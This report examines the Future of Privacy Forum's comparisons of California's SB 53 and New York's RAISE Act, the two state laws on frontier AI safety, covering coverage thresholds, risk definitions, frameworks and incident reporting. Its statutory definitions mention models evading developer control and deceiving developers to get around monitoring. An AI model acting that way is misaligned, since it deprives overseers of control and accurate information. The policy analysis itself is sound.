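# The Future of Privacy Forum's comparisons of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

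## What did the Future of Privacy Forum publish, and when?

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit think tank in Washington that works on privacy and technology policy. In October 2025 and January 2026, it compared the first two US state laws on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. The laws are California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Each time, FPF published a blog post and a chart that sets the two texts side by side. It wrote mainly for companies that would have to comply, and it did not call on anyone to pass or reject either law in any of the four documents. The January pair replaces the October pair as a guide to New York law, because New York's governor and legislature had agreed in the meantime to rewrite their act.

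FPF has a team that follows state bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey of that year's bills, describes FPF's purpose as "advancing principled data practices in support of emerging technologies". Tatiana Rice is FPF's senior director of US legislation. Justine Gluck, an AI policy analyst, created both charts.

### The two laws and their common ancestor

Both laws descend from SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Before training a model, developers would have had to set up safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for repeat violations. Critics called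 the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the first of the two posts. In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He then convened a group of experts, who stressed whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices in their report.

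Wiener followed up in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which FPF also calls TFAIA. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law doesn't require audits or a kill switch, and it imposes no duties before training. It also protects employee whistleblowers and calls for a public computing cluster.

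New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047. It kept the 72-hour deadline, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines in the tens of millions of dollars. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign the bill, and FPF published its first comparison before she did.

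### How New York rewrote its act

New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass a second bill to amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the governor negotiates these changes, called chapter amendments, with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, and that they may be technical or substantial. The signed text therefore differs from the agreed text for some months.

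Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms on 19 December 2025. The amendment was a condition of her approval, according to *The new frontier*, an article from IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Gounardes introduced the second bill in the Senate as S8828 on 8 January 2026; its Assembly counterpart was A9449, the number that FPF uses. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the printed text of S8828, repeals the whole article that the RAISE Act had added to the state's business law and replaces it with a new one.

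The second bill, S8828, took longer than FPF expected in January, when it wrote that the legislature would probably adopt the changes within weeks. The Senate passed the bill on 28 January. The Assembly substituted it for A9449 and passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. These dates come from BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), a tracker that uses the legislature's own data.

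The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the date has caused some confusion. The bill as passed had a 90-day delay, as the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* noted, but Section 3 of the amending act replaced it with the 2027 date. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, had cited reports of the 2027 date but cautioned that the final version had not yet come out. The original delay, counted from Hochul's signature, ended on 19 March 2026, eight days before she signed the change, so on paper the old version seems to have been in force for about a week.

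| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 12 June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| Early October 2025 | FPF publishes its first post and chart |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act, with amendments agreed |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| January 2026 | FPF publishes its second post and chart |
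| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amending act |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect in its amended form |

### The October 2025 comparison

FPF's survey of state AI bills, *The State of State AI*, is also dated October 2025, and the first post refers to it as a recent report. Gluck and colleagues counted 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, which is why other trackers' totals exceed 1,000. About 9 percent of the 210 had become law. Bills on frontier or foundation models were only 2.9 percent of the total, and the survey has a short section on them.

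That section describes two features of the California and New York bills. They put duties on the developers of models, whereas most bills about particular uses of AI focus on the businesses that deploy it. They also require less than SB 1047 did, which the survey tentatively attributes to legislators wanting to avoid complex technical mandates that might hold back innovation. Similar bills had appeared in Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois. The section's description of SB 53 as awaiting Newsom's signature was already out of date when it was published.

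The post and the chart are much more detailed. The post explains SB 53, traces how it shrank from SB 1047, and ends by summarizing how it differed from the New York bill. FPF concluded that, broadly, SB 53 had more detailed requirements and the RAISE Act had stricter enforcement. FPF said the most important question for the following months was whether Hochul would use chapter amendments to bring the New York bill closer to California's law.

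*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, an eight-page chart by Justine Gluck, has four parts: scope, compliance requirements, other requirements and enforcement. Each row covers one topic. The first column summarizes SB 53 and the second summarizes the RAISE Act, both with section numbers. The third column contains Gluck's comparison. Red text marks the key differences. In the row on releasing dangerous models, for example, the California column has only "N/A", the New York column describes the ban, and the third column adds the exceptions to it and the fact that SB 1047 had once contained a similar ban.

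Much of the third column covers what the differences mean in practice for a company subject to both laws. Gluck points out where vague wording could leave firms unsure what will satisfy the state, where a short deadline could force quicker revisions, and where a developer can reuse a document it already publishes. In her introduction, she likewise writes that the differences "may affect entities seeking to comply with the laws".

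An appendix on the last page lists six ways in which SB 1047 differed from its two successors, covering duties before training, the shutdown capability, the keeping of test records, audits, incident reporting and penalties. It is a useful summary of what legislators gave up after the veto, though the entry on test records seems inconsistent with the rest of the chart. Gluck writes there that neither successor has a comparable duty to retain test results, but her New York column, some pages earlier, lists a duty to record information on tests and, when reasonably possible, to retain it. The entry may mean only that SB 1047 set a longer period, but a reader who turned straight to the appendix would miss the New York duty.

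Both the post and the chart give the New York bill's number incorrectly as "A 6953". The bill was A6453 in the Assembly and S6953 in the Senate, according to the sponsor's press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). FPF combined the Assembly's letter with the Senate's number. The chart's link leads to the right bill.

### The January 2026 comparison

After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, FPF published a new post, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and a new chart. The post describes the two laws as largely identical in scope and core requirements, then covers their remaining differences. It also has a section on what New York gave up from the bill's earlier form, where FPF names the ban on releasing dangerous models as perhaps the most significant loss. A footnote contains another small numbering error, saying the legislature passed version A of the Assembly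 bill, while the amending act refers to version B.

The second chart, Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, has the same title and layout as the first, but much of its New York column now reads "Identical" or "Largely Identical". It omits the row on the release ban and includes a new one on a registration scheme for large developers, which New York added during the negotiations and California does not have. The list of main differences at the top grew from four items in October, starting with the ban, to five in January, including the deadline for reporting incidents and the power of New York's regulator to make its own rules.

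When Gluck made this chart, the amendments were still a bill that the legislature could have changed, but it does not seem to have done so. BillSponsor's record shows no amendment to S8828 between its introduction and its passage, and the section numbers Gluck cites match those in the enacted article. The January chart can therefore serve as a guide to the law that takes effect in 2027. The New York column of the October chart describes a text that the state has since repealed, so it is now useful as a record of what the legislature wanted before negotiations with the governor. The California columns of the two charts are nearly the same.

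In its January post, FPF also discussed federal pressure on state AI laws. Hochul had signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump issued an executive order that, as Skadden reported, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws at odds with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. FPF called the order's practical effect unclear. It thought the two state laws might become models for a federal law or be challenged in court.

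### What has changed since January 2026

FPF appears not to have revised the comparison since. It has published two broader lists of AI laws that include both acts. *Enacted AI Legislation* (February 2026) gives each law a paragraph and refers readers to the two posts for more. It is less accurate than the charts. It puts the casualty threshold for a catastrophe under SB 53 at more than 100, while both charts give 50, and it lists A9449 as enacted before the Assembly had voted on the amendments. *From Proposal to Passage* covers 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025 and gives the correct starting date for the RAISE Act, 1 January 2027.

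By late 2026 New York was preparing for that date. The act creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, and the office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Newsday). Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a kill switch, the idea that had helped make SB 1047 so contentious. In November the office opened registration for large developers, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

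SB 53 has been in force since the start of 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), treats California as still deciding how to implement it. The law's definitions may also change, since the state's Department of Technology can recommend new ones before 1 January 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them. FPF's charts describe SB 53 as Newsom signed it, so a company that relies on them should check the California code for later amendments.

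More significantly, the charts omit Illinois, which enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it draws heavily on the California and New York laws but is the first to require independent safety audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, is one comparison that includes Illinois.

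## Which developers and which risks did FPF say the laws cover?

In January 2026, FPF correctly reported that SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover nearly the same developers and define catastrophic risk in the same words. The RAISE Act as passed covered developers based on how much they had spent on computing. FPF's October account of which developers that version and SB 53 would cover is broadly right. However, FPF's posts misstate how the definition of catastrophic risk works and get the New York bill's causation test wrong in two ways.

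### Who counts as a developer

In all three texts, coverage depends first on whether the computation used to train a model exceeds 10^26 arithmetic operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies this threshold to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model above the threshold is a frontier developer. Computation used for fine-tuning and other later modifications counts toward the total. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

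New York's legislature first chose a test based on spending. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as passed, a frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The bill calculated that cost from the final training run alone, at average US cloud prices when training began, so it excluded failed experiments and ignored private discounts. The only class of developer it defined was the large developer, which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

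The bill also had a rule for distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains similar abilities at much lower cost. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

The amendments replaced these tests with California's. The New York Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* kept the earlier bill's territorial limit and narrowed its exemption for universities.

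| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute | Same as SB 53 |
| Distilled models | No special rule | Included above $5 million in compute | No special rule |
| Basic class | Frontier developer | None | Frontier developer |
| Upper class | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
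| University research | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt only for universities in New York |
| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as RAISE as passed |

Gluck's January chart is mostly accurate on this, but it omits the new limit on the university exemption. A Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model and offered it in New York would have to comply with the amended act, but the chart implies that any accredited university doing academic research is exempt. The amended act also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium in New York.

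Most companies that work with AI fall outside both laws. Law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company isn't a frontier developer if it only uses, licenses or hosts other developers' models, or builds applications on them.

### Three invented developers

Three invented companies show how the tests differ. Alder spends $150 million on a training run and has $200 million in annual revenue. Birch spends $80 million on a run and has $2 billion in revenue. Cedar has trained only one model, which it distilled from another company's frontier model for $6 million. In this example, Alder's and Birch's models are general-purpose and were trained with more than 10^26 operations, Cedar's training used far fewer, and all three companies offer their models in New York.

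| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder ($150 million run, $200 million revenue) | Frontier developer | Large developer | Frontier developer |
| Birch ($80 million run, $2 billion revenue) | Large frontier developer | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
| Cedar ($6 million distillation) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the $5 million rule, Cedar's model would have been a frontier model under the RAISE Act as passed. But the duties fell only on large developers, and Cedar had spent only $6 million of the $100 million needed to qualify as one. The rule mattered mainly to companies like Alder, which would have had to comply for its smaller distilled models as well as its largest one. Gluck wrote in October that the bill extended to smaller models but that its high cost threshold narrowed the set of developers.

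In the same chart, Gluck wrote that SB 53 "may subject more entities to compliance than the RAISE Act". The example supports her, since SB 53 covers both Alder and Birch while the RAISE Act as passed covers only Alder. The number of developers covered only by SB 53 would probably have grown, because as computing gets cheaper, more developers can exceed 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, as Birch does.

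The RAISE Act as passed was broader than SB 53 in a few ways, though. It did not require a model to be general-purpose, so it could have covered a very large specialized model, such as one for driving or chemistry, that SB 53 leaves out. It also treated a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model as that model's large developer, whereas SB 53 applies to whoever trained the model. These cases seem too rare to change the overall comparison.

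FPF's January post appears to contradict its October chart. In the post, FPF wrote that the original $100 million threshold would have reached a different and "potentially broader" group of companies than the $500 million revenue line does. That could be true if only large developers are counted. Alder was a large developer under the old text but isn't a large frontier developer under the new one, and the opposite is true of Birch, so the old group was larger if more companies are like Alder than like Birch. But the amended act also covers frontier developers below the revenue line. When they are included, the act covers more companies than the original did, apart from the rare exceptions, so the October statement is the better guide.

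The January post also describes the old threshold as annual compute spending, but the bill set no time period. A developer that spent $60 million on each of two qualifying distilled models over three years would have reached the threshold.

FPF states in both charts that neither law applies to small developers, but this is true only of the heavier duties. The basic class of frontier developer has no minimum revenue, so a start-up with no income enters it on beginning a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. Elsewhere in the October chart, Gluck acknowledges that even smaller firms must publish transparency reports if they meet the definition.

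### Catastrophic risk and critical harm

SB 53's duties center on catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

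- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A catastrophic risk requires both large-scale harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. Both of FPF's posts list the harm threshold and the three kinds of conduct as four items joined by "or", so any one of them would be enough. That reading would include a model that slipped out of its user's control for a minute and hurt nobody. It would also include a model whose bad medical advice killed 60 patients, although bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct. Neither case meets the statutory definition. Both charts have the structure right, which makes them a more reliable guide to the definition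 than the posts.

For the second kind of conduct, the charts refer to anything that would "constitute a crime", while SB 53 names four crimes and adds cyberattacks. The charts' wording obscures a difference from the RAISE Act as passed, which included any crime in New York's penal law that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. That bill's corresponding term, critical harm, required the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through either one of the same four types of weapon or a model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention.

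Gluck concluded in October that SB 53 "defines risk more broadly". It does in two respects, since it requires fewer victims and separately lists models that evade control. The New York bill was broader in other respects. It would have covered arson by a model acting alone that caused $2 billion in damage, which SB 53 would cover only if the model had also evaded control. Unlike SB 53, the bill did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and it had no exclusion for information already publicly available elsewhere.

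The October chart has several smaller errors on these definitions. It calls SB 53's threshold "higher", giving the example of 50 deaths against New York's 100, but 50 is the lower threshold and makes the definition wider, as the chart's own conclusion implies. The chart also quotes the New York bill as covering models that act with "limited human intervention". That phrase is from an earlier version. The version the Legislature passed has "no meaningful human intervention", which is harder to meet. Gluck seems to have combined two versions of the bill, since the chart includes the $5 million minimum for distilled models, which the earlier version lacked.

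Gluck also changed her view of California's phrase "expert-level assistance" between the charts, although the wording had not changed. In October she called it a lower bar than New York's requirement that a developer's activities have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. In January she called it "a relatively high standard". The October comparison was doubtful because "expert-level assistance" describes what the model does, while New York's requirement concerns how far the developer contributed to the harm. The closer match in SB 53 is the requirement that the developer's activity "materially contribute".

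#### The causation test

The RAISE Act as passed limited a developer's responsibility when another person used its model to do harm. If a terrorist used a model to build a weapon, for example, the harm would count as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the terrorist's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. This test applied only to harm by "an intervening human actor", so it did not cover a model that attacked a power grid on its own.

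Gluck summarizes the test correctly in the New York column of her October chart, but in the comparison column she applies it to all harm. Both of FPF's posts contain the same error. The error makes the bill look more lenient toward developers than it was, especially for autonomous models.

The comparison column and both posts also reverse the third condition. In October the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) wrote that the harm "could not have been" reasonably prevented, but the bill required that someone could have prevented it. FPF's version would hold a developer responsible only for harm it could not reasonably have prevented. The amendments removed the whole test, so the mistake no longer affects compliance, but it still distorts the January post's account of what New York gave up.

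### The ban on deploying dangerous models

The RAISE Act as passed banned any deployment that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included the developer's own use of the model as well as its release to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and complying with the law. A company could therefore have broken the ban by using a dangerous model internally, even if it never released it. SB 53 uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties.

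FPF labeled the ban "strict liability" in its October post and chart. Under strict liability, a person is responsible for a harm even if they were not careless and did not intend it. The ban instead depended on whether a risk was unreasonable, which is close to the test for negligence, and a developer could violate it before any harm occurred. The bill also let developers argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

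The label was partly defensible. The bill's rule against false statements applied only to developers who acted "knowingly", but the ban had no such condition, so a developer that honestly misjudged a risk could still have violated it. However, the state would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, and a company with good evidence that its precautions were adequate would have had a credible defense. FPF dropped the label in January.

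Hochul's amendments removed the ban. DWT reports that in her signing memorandum she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her objection was to the bill as a whole, but it applies well to the ban, because the text did not specify how a developer or a court should decide when a risk becomes unreasonable.

The laws still restrict the release of risky models, but less directly. Both require large frontier developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a company that promises not to release models above a certain level of risk could break the law by releasing one. However, the company sets that level itself, whereas the RAISE Act as passed would have let the state ask a court to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

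### The territorial limit and the Constitution

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that this also limits what states may do, even where Congress has passed no law. Under this limit, known as the Dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place a burden on interstate commerce that clearly outweighs the local benefit. Challengers sometimes also argue that a state is regulating business that takes place entirely outside its borders.

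The RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and SB 53 has no equivalent limit. In January, FPF reasoned that New York's act "may be more likely" to survive a challenge under this doctrine. The argument has some merit, because the RAISE Act doesn't apply to a model that a company trains in Texas and never makes available in New York, while SB 53 doesn't expressly exclude models with no connection to California.

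In practice, the advantage is probably small. DWT reads the New York act as applying to developers who make their models available in the state, and most commercial models are available there over the internet. A developer also cannot limit its compliance to New York, because everyone sees the same documents on its website. Courts often presume that a state law without a territorial clause applies only within the state, which would reduce the difference from SB 53. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on the sale of pork, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The ruling made it harder to challenge a state law merely because it affects other states.

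The amended RAISE Act may have a legal weakness that SB 53 lacks. Its exemption for universities in New York disadvantages out-of-state universities, and the dormant Commerce Clause is mainly concerned with this kind of discrimination. A challenger would still have to show that the exemption affects interstate commerce, and a court could strike down only the exemption. FPF did not discuss this problem, which is not apparent from the January chart's summary of the exemption.

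Gluck gives another reason to think SB 53 reaches further, writing that it "was explicitly framed to go beyond state borders". The quote refers to Newsom presenting the law as a blueprint for other states, which does not affect whether it applies to companies outside California.

### Who may revise the rules

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend to the legislature whether to change them. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify that a company qualifies. According to FPF, earlier drafts would have let California's attorney general revise the definitions directly.

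In both charts, FPF understates the department's duty by writing that it "may" make recommendations before 2027. The California Legislature used "shall" and made the task annual. But in the October chart's introduction, FPF overstates the department's power to advise by calling it "broader regulatory authority".

New York gave its regulator more freedom. The new office in the Department of Financial Services may issue any rules it needs to implement the act, and it may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. The possibilities the legislature named include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending the office their frontier AI frameworks. DWT expects that the department, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, may seek a similar leading role in AI.

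The statute sets the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, so the office probably could not change them by rule, though it could clarify how to apply them. Its rules are therefore more likely to change what covered developers must do than to bring new developers under the act. California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power, to decide which federal incident-reporting rules developers can follow instead of the state's own.

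FPF described this contrast accurately in January, with one exception. Gluck wrote that SB 53 "builds in definitional adaptability absent in RAISE". That was true of the bill she compared in October, but the amended act requires New York's office to publish an annual report, starting in 2028, with any updates to the act that it recommends. These can include changes to the definitions, although the office doesn't have to review the definitions every year, as California must.

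## What did FPF say developers must publish and report?

FPF got the main duties right. Both states now require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. FPF's mistakes mostly concern who has each duty and which events count as serious incidents. In several places it described SB 53 as broader than it is, and its January chart of New York's amended act lists two provisions that the amendments had removed.

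### California's frontier AI framework

A frontier AI framework is the document in which a large frontier developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The enacted text of SB 53, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover:

1. how the developer uses national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
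2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the mitigations it applies;
4. how it reviews those assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house;
5. its use of outside assessors;
6. when it updates the framework, and when it considers a model changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. how it secures unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it;
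8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that makes sure all this happens;
10. how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

Developers decide what to write under each heading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing in the bill's last days in the legislature, explains that SB 53 sets no standards for these disclosures. It only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A company could presumably write that it uses no outside assessors. But a company that publishes a commitment breaks the law if it fails to keep it.

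The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The charts state this rule correctly, but both of FPF's posts describe the framework as an annual publication, even though a developer whose review leads to no changes has nothing new to publish.

Developers may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

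### New York's safety and security protocol

The text of the RAISE Act, as passed by the New York Legislature, required a large developer to put a safety and security protocol in place before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe protections against critical harm, cybersecurity measures and testing procedures, and make senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

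Officials could also have seen the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Gluck left this access out of her October chart, although it would have let the state read trade secrets and security details withheld from the public. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text but does not expressly give officials the right to see it.

Gluck concluded, fairly, that SB 53 specified the document's contents in more detail, while the New York bill required more information on testing. She added that the bill offered little detail on which tests a developer had to run. The bill named no tests, but it listed what the tests had to examine, including whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, or use it to create another frontier model.

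The bill also required developers to keep test results while the model was deployed and for five years afterward, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Gluck's summary applies "when reasonably possible" to keeping the records, but the bill applies it to making them. Gluck also says SB 1047 set the same period, so her appendix is wrong to deny that that bill had a comparable duty.

Her view that New York went further by requiring the protocol before deployment is also doubtful. SB 53 requires a framework from every large frontier developer, whether or not it has deployed a model. A company with enough revenue becomes a large frontier developer when it starts training its first frontier model, so on a plain reading, California's duty begins earlier.

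### "Approach" and "handle"

The amendments replaced the protocol with California's framework and its ten subjects. Gluck noticed in January that California has developers describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York has them describe how they "handle" it. She thought the difference might have no practical effect, since the lists that follow are identical, but that "handles" could suggest a slightly greater expectation that the company has put its procedures into practice.

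That reading is plausible, but both laws separately require the developer to implement and comply with its framework, so the verb probably adds little. Gluck missed a more important difference in the same sentence. The New York State Senate's printed text requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. SB 53 doesn't include those words, and her quotation of the New York sentence omits them. A company with a brief California framework might therefore have to expand it for New York.

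### Transparency reports

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. New York had no such requirement until the amendments copied California's. In both states, a developer can include the information in a system card or model card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. Gluck noted that this may make compliance easier.

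Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their frameworks. FPF wrongly wrote in its October post that all frontier developers must publish these summaries, and it repeated this for New York in its January post. Both charts contain the same mistake. Alder, the invented company with $200 million in revenue, would have to publish only the basic facts, because the summaries cover assessments made under a framework, which Alder doesn't need to have.

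The charts also overstate what companies must publish about models they use internally. Gluck wrote in both that developers' public transparency reports must include a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to send those summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and exempts the summaries from public records requests. The Assembly committee lists removing them from public disclosure among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. Gluck also described the duty to send the summaries to the state in the charts' California column, so the charts contradict themselves.

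The public can still read how a company says it manages internal risks, because that is the tenth subject of the framework. If the company later releases the model, its transparency report might also summarize some of the same assessments. But a company that uses a powerful model only internally doesn't have to publish what its assessments found. The state may not make much use of the summaries it receives, either. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) point out in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that neither law explains how officials should analyze them.

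New York also receives these summaries. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule for them and inform the state, but in New York the office must agree to it. Gluck's January chart omits this difference.

FPF's January documents don't mention the ban on misleading statements. This is a more serious omission because developers write their own frameworks, and the ban is one of the few checks on what they publish. Both laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large ones from making them about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Gluck mentioned a ban of this kind in October, but only in the New York column.

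### New York's ownership filing

The amendments added a filing that California doesn't require. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5 percent, or who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only holders of 50 percent or more, which means many would have no owners to list.

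The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost the company $1,000 a day. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts.

FPF described the filing accurately, apart from two details. It wrote that the fees large developers pay support the disclosure program, but the act lets the state charge them for the cost of administering all the act's requirements. Gluck also wrote in January that neither law imposes duties before training, but a company that is already a large frontier developer needs a current statement on file before it can develop its next model in New York.

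### Which incidents count

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of these:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
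- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Gluck's summary of this definition is too broad in both charts. She included property loss under loss of control, and FPF's October post refers to "major property damage". If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $10 million of data without hurting anyone, FPF's version would require a report, but the statute wouldn't unless the model had also deceived its developer as the fourth item describes. She also left out an exception to the fourth item for tests designed to provoke deception. Without it, a company that tested its models thoroughly would have more incidents to report than one that didn't.

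The RAISE Act as passed defined a "safety incident" differently. The term covered actual critical harm, as well as several other events if they provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. These events included the theft of weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. A foreign government's theft of a model's weights could have qualified on the day it happened, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, such a theft counts only once it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. Gluck called the incidents in the two texts "comparable" in October, which understates this difference. SB 53 was also broader until legislators limited some categories to events that cause harm.

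### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that one has occurred, or learn facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

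Suppose an intruder alters the weights of a model made by Birch, the invented company with $2 billion in revenue, and a warehouse robot running on the model breaks a worker's arm. On day 0, Birch finds logs that make it reasonable to believe the tampering caused the injury. On day 5, it confirms this.

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if discovery means confirmation | Day 5 | Day 20 |
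| SB 53, if a reasonable belief counts as discovery | Day 0 | Day 15 |
| RAISE as amended | Day 0 | Day 3 |
| Both laws, if Birch discovers an imminent danger on day 0 | Day 0 | Day 1 |

If discovery means confirmation, New York's deadline comes 17 days before California's, 12 because the reporting period is shorter and five because it starts earlier. Birch might argue that the word "or" in the New York act lets it wait for confirmation and report by day 8. A court would probably disagree, because that reading would leave the reasonable-belief rule with no effect.

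Gluck wrote in October that New York's "reasonable belief" and "demonstrable evidence" standards raised the bar for what counts as a reportable incident and required action before anyone had confirmed harm. The second point is correct for reasonable belief, which lowers the bar because a company must report while it is still unsure. City & State (2025), a New York political news outlet, describes the standard the same way. It reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, with reports only of incidents that had definitely happened, and that legislative leaders won the stricter rule back.

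According to FPF's January post, New York's reporting period starts when a developer forms a reasonable belief. Under the act, it starts when the developer learns facts sufficient for that belief, so a company can't gain time by putting off the conclusion.

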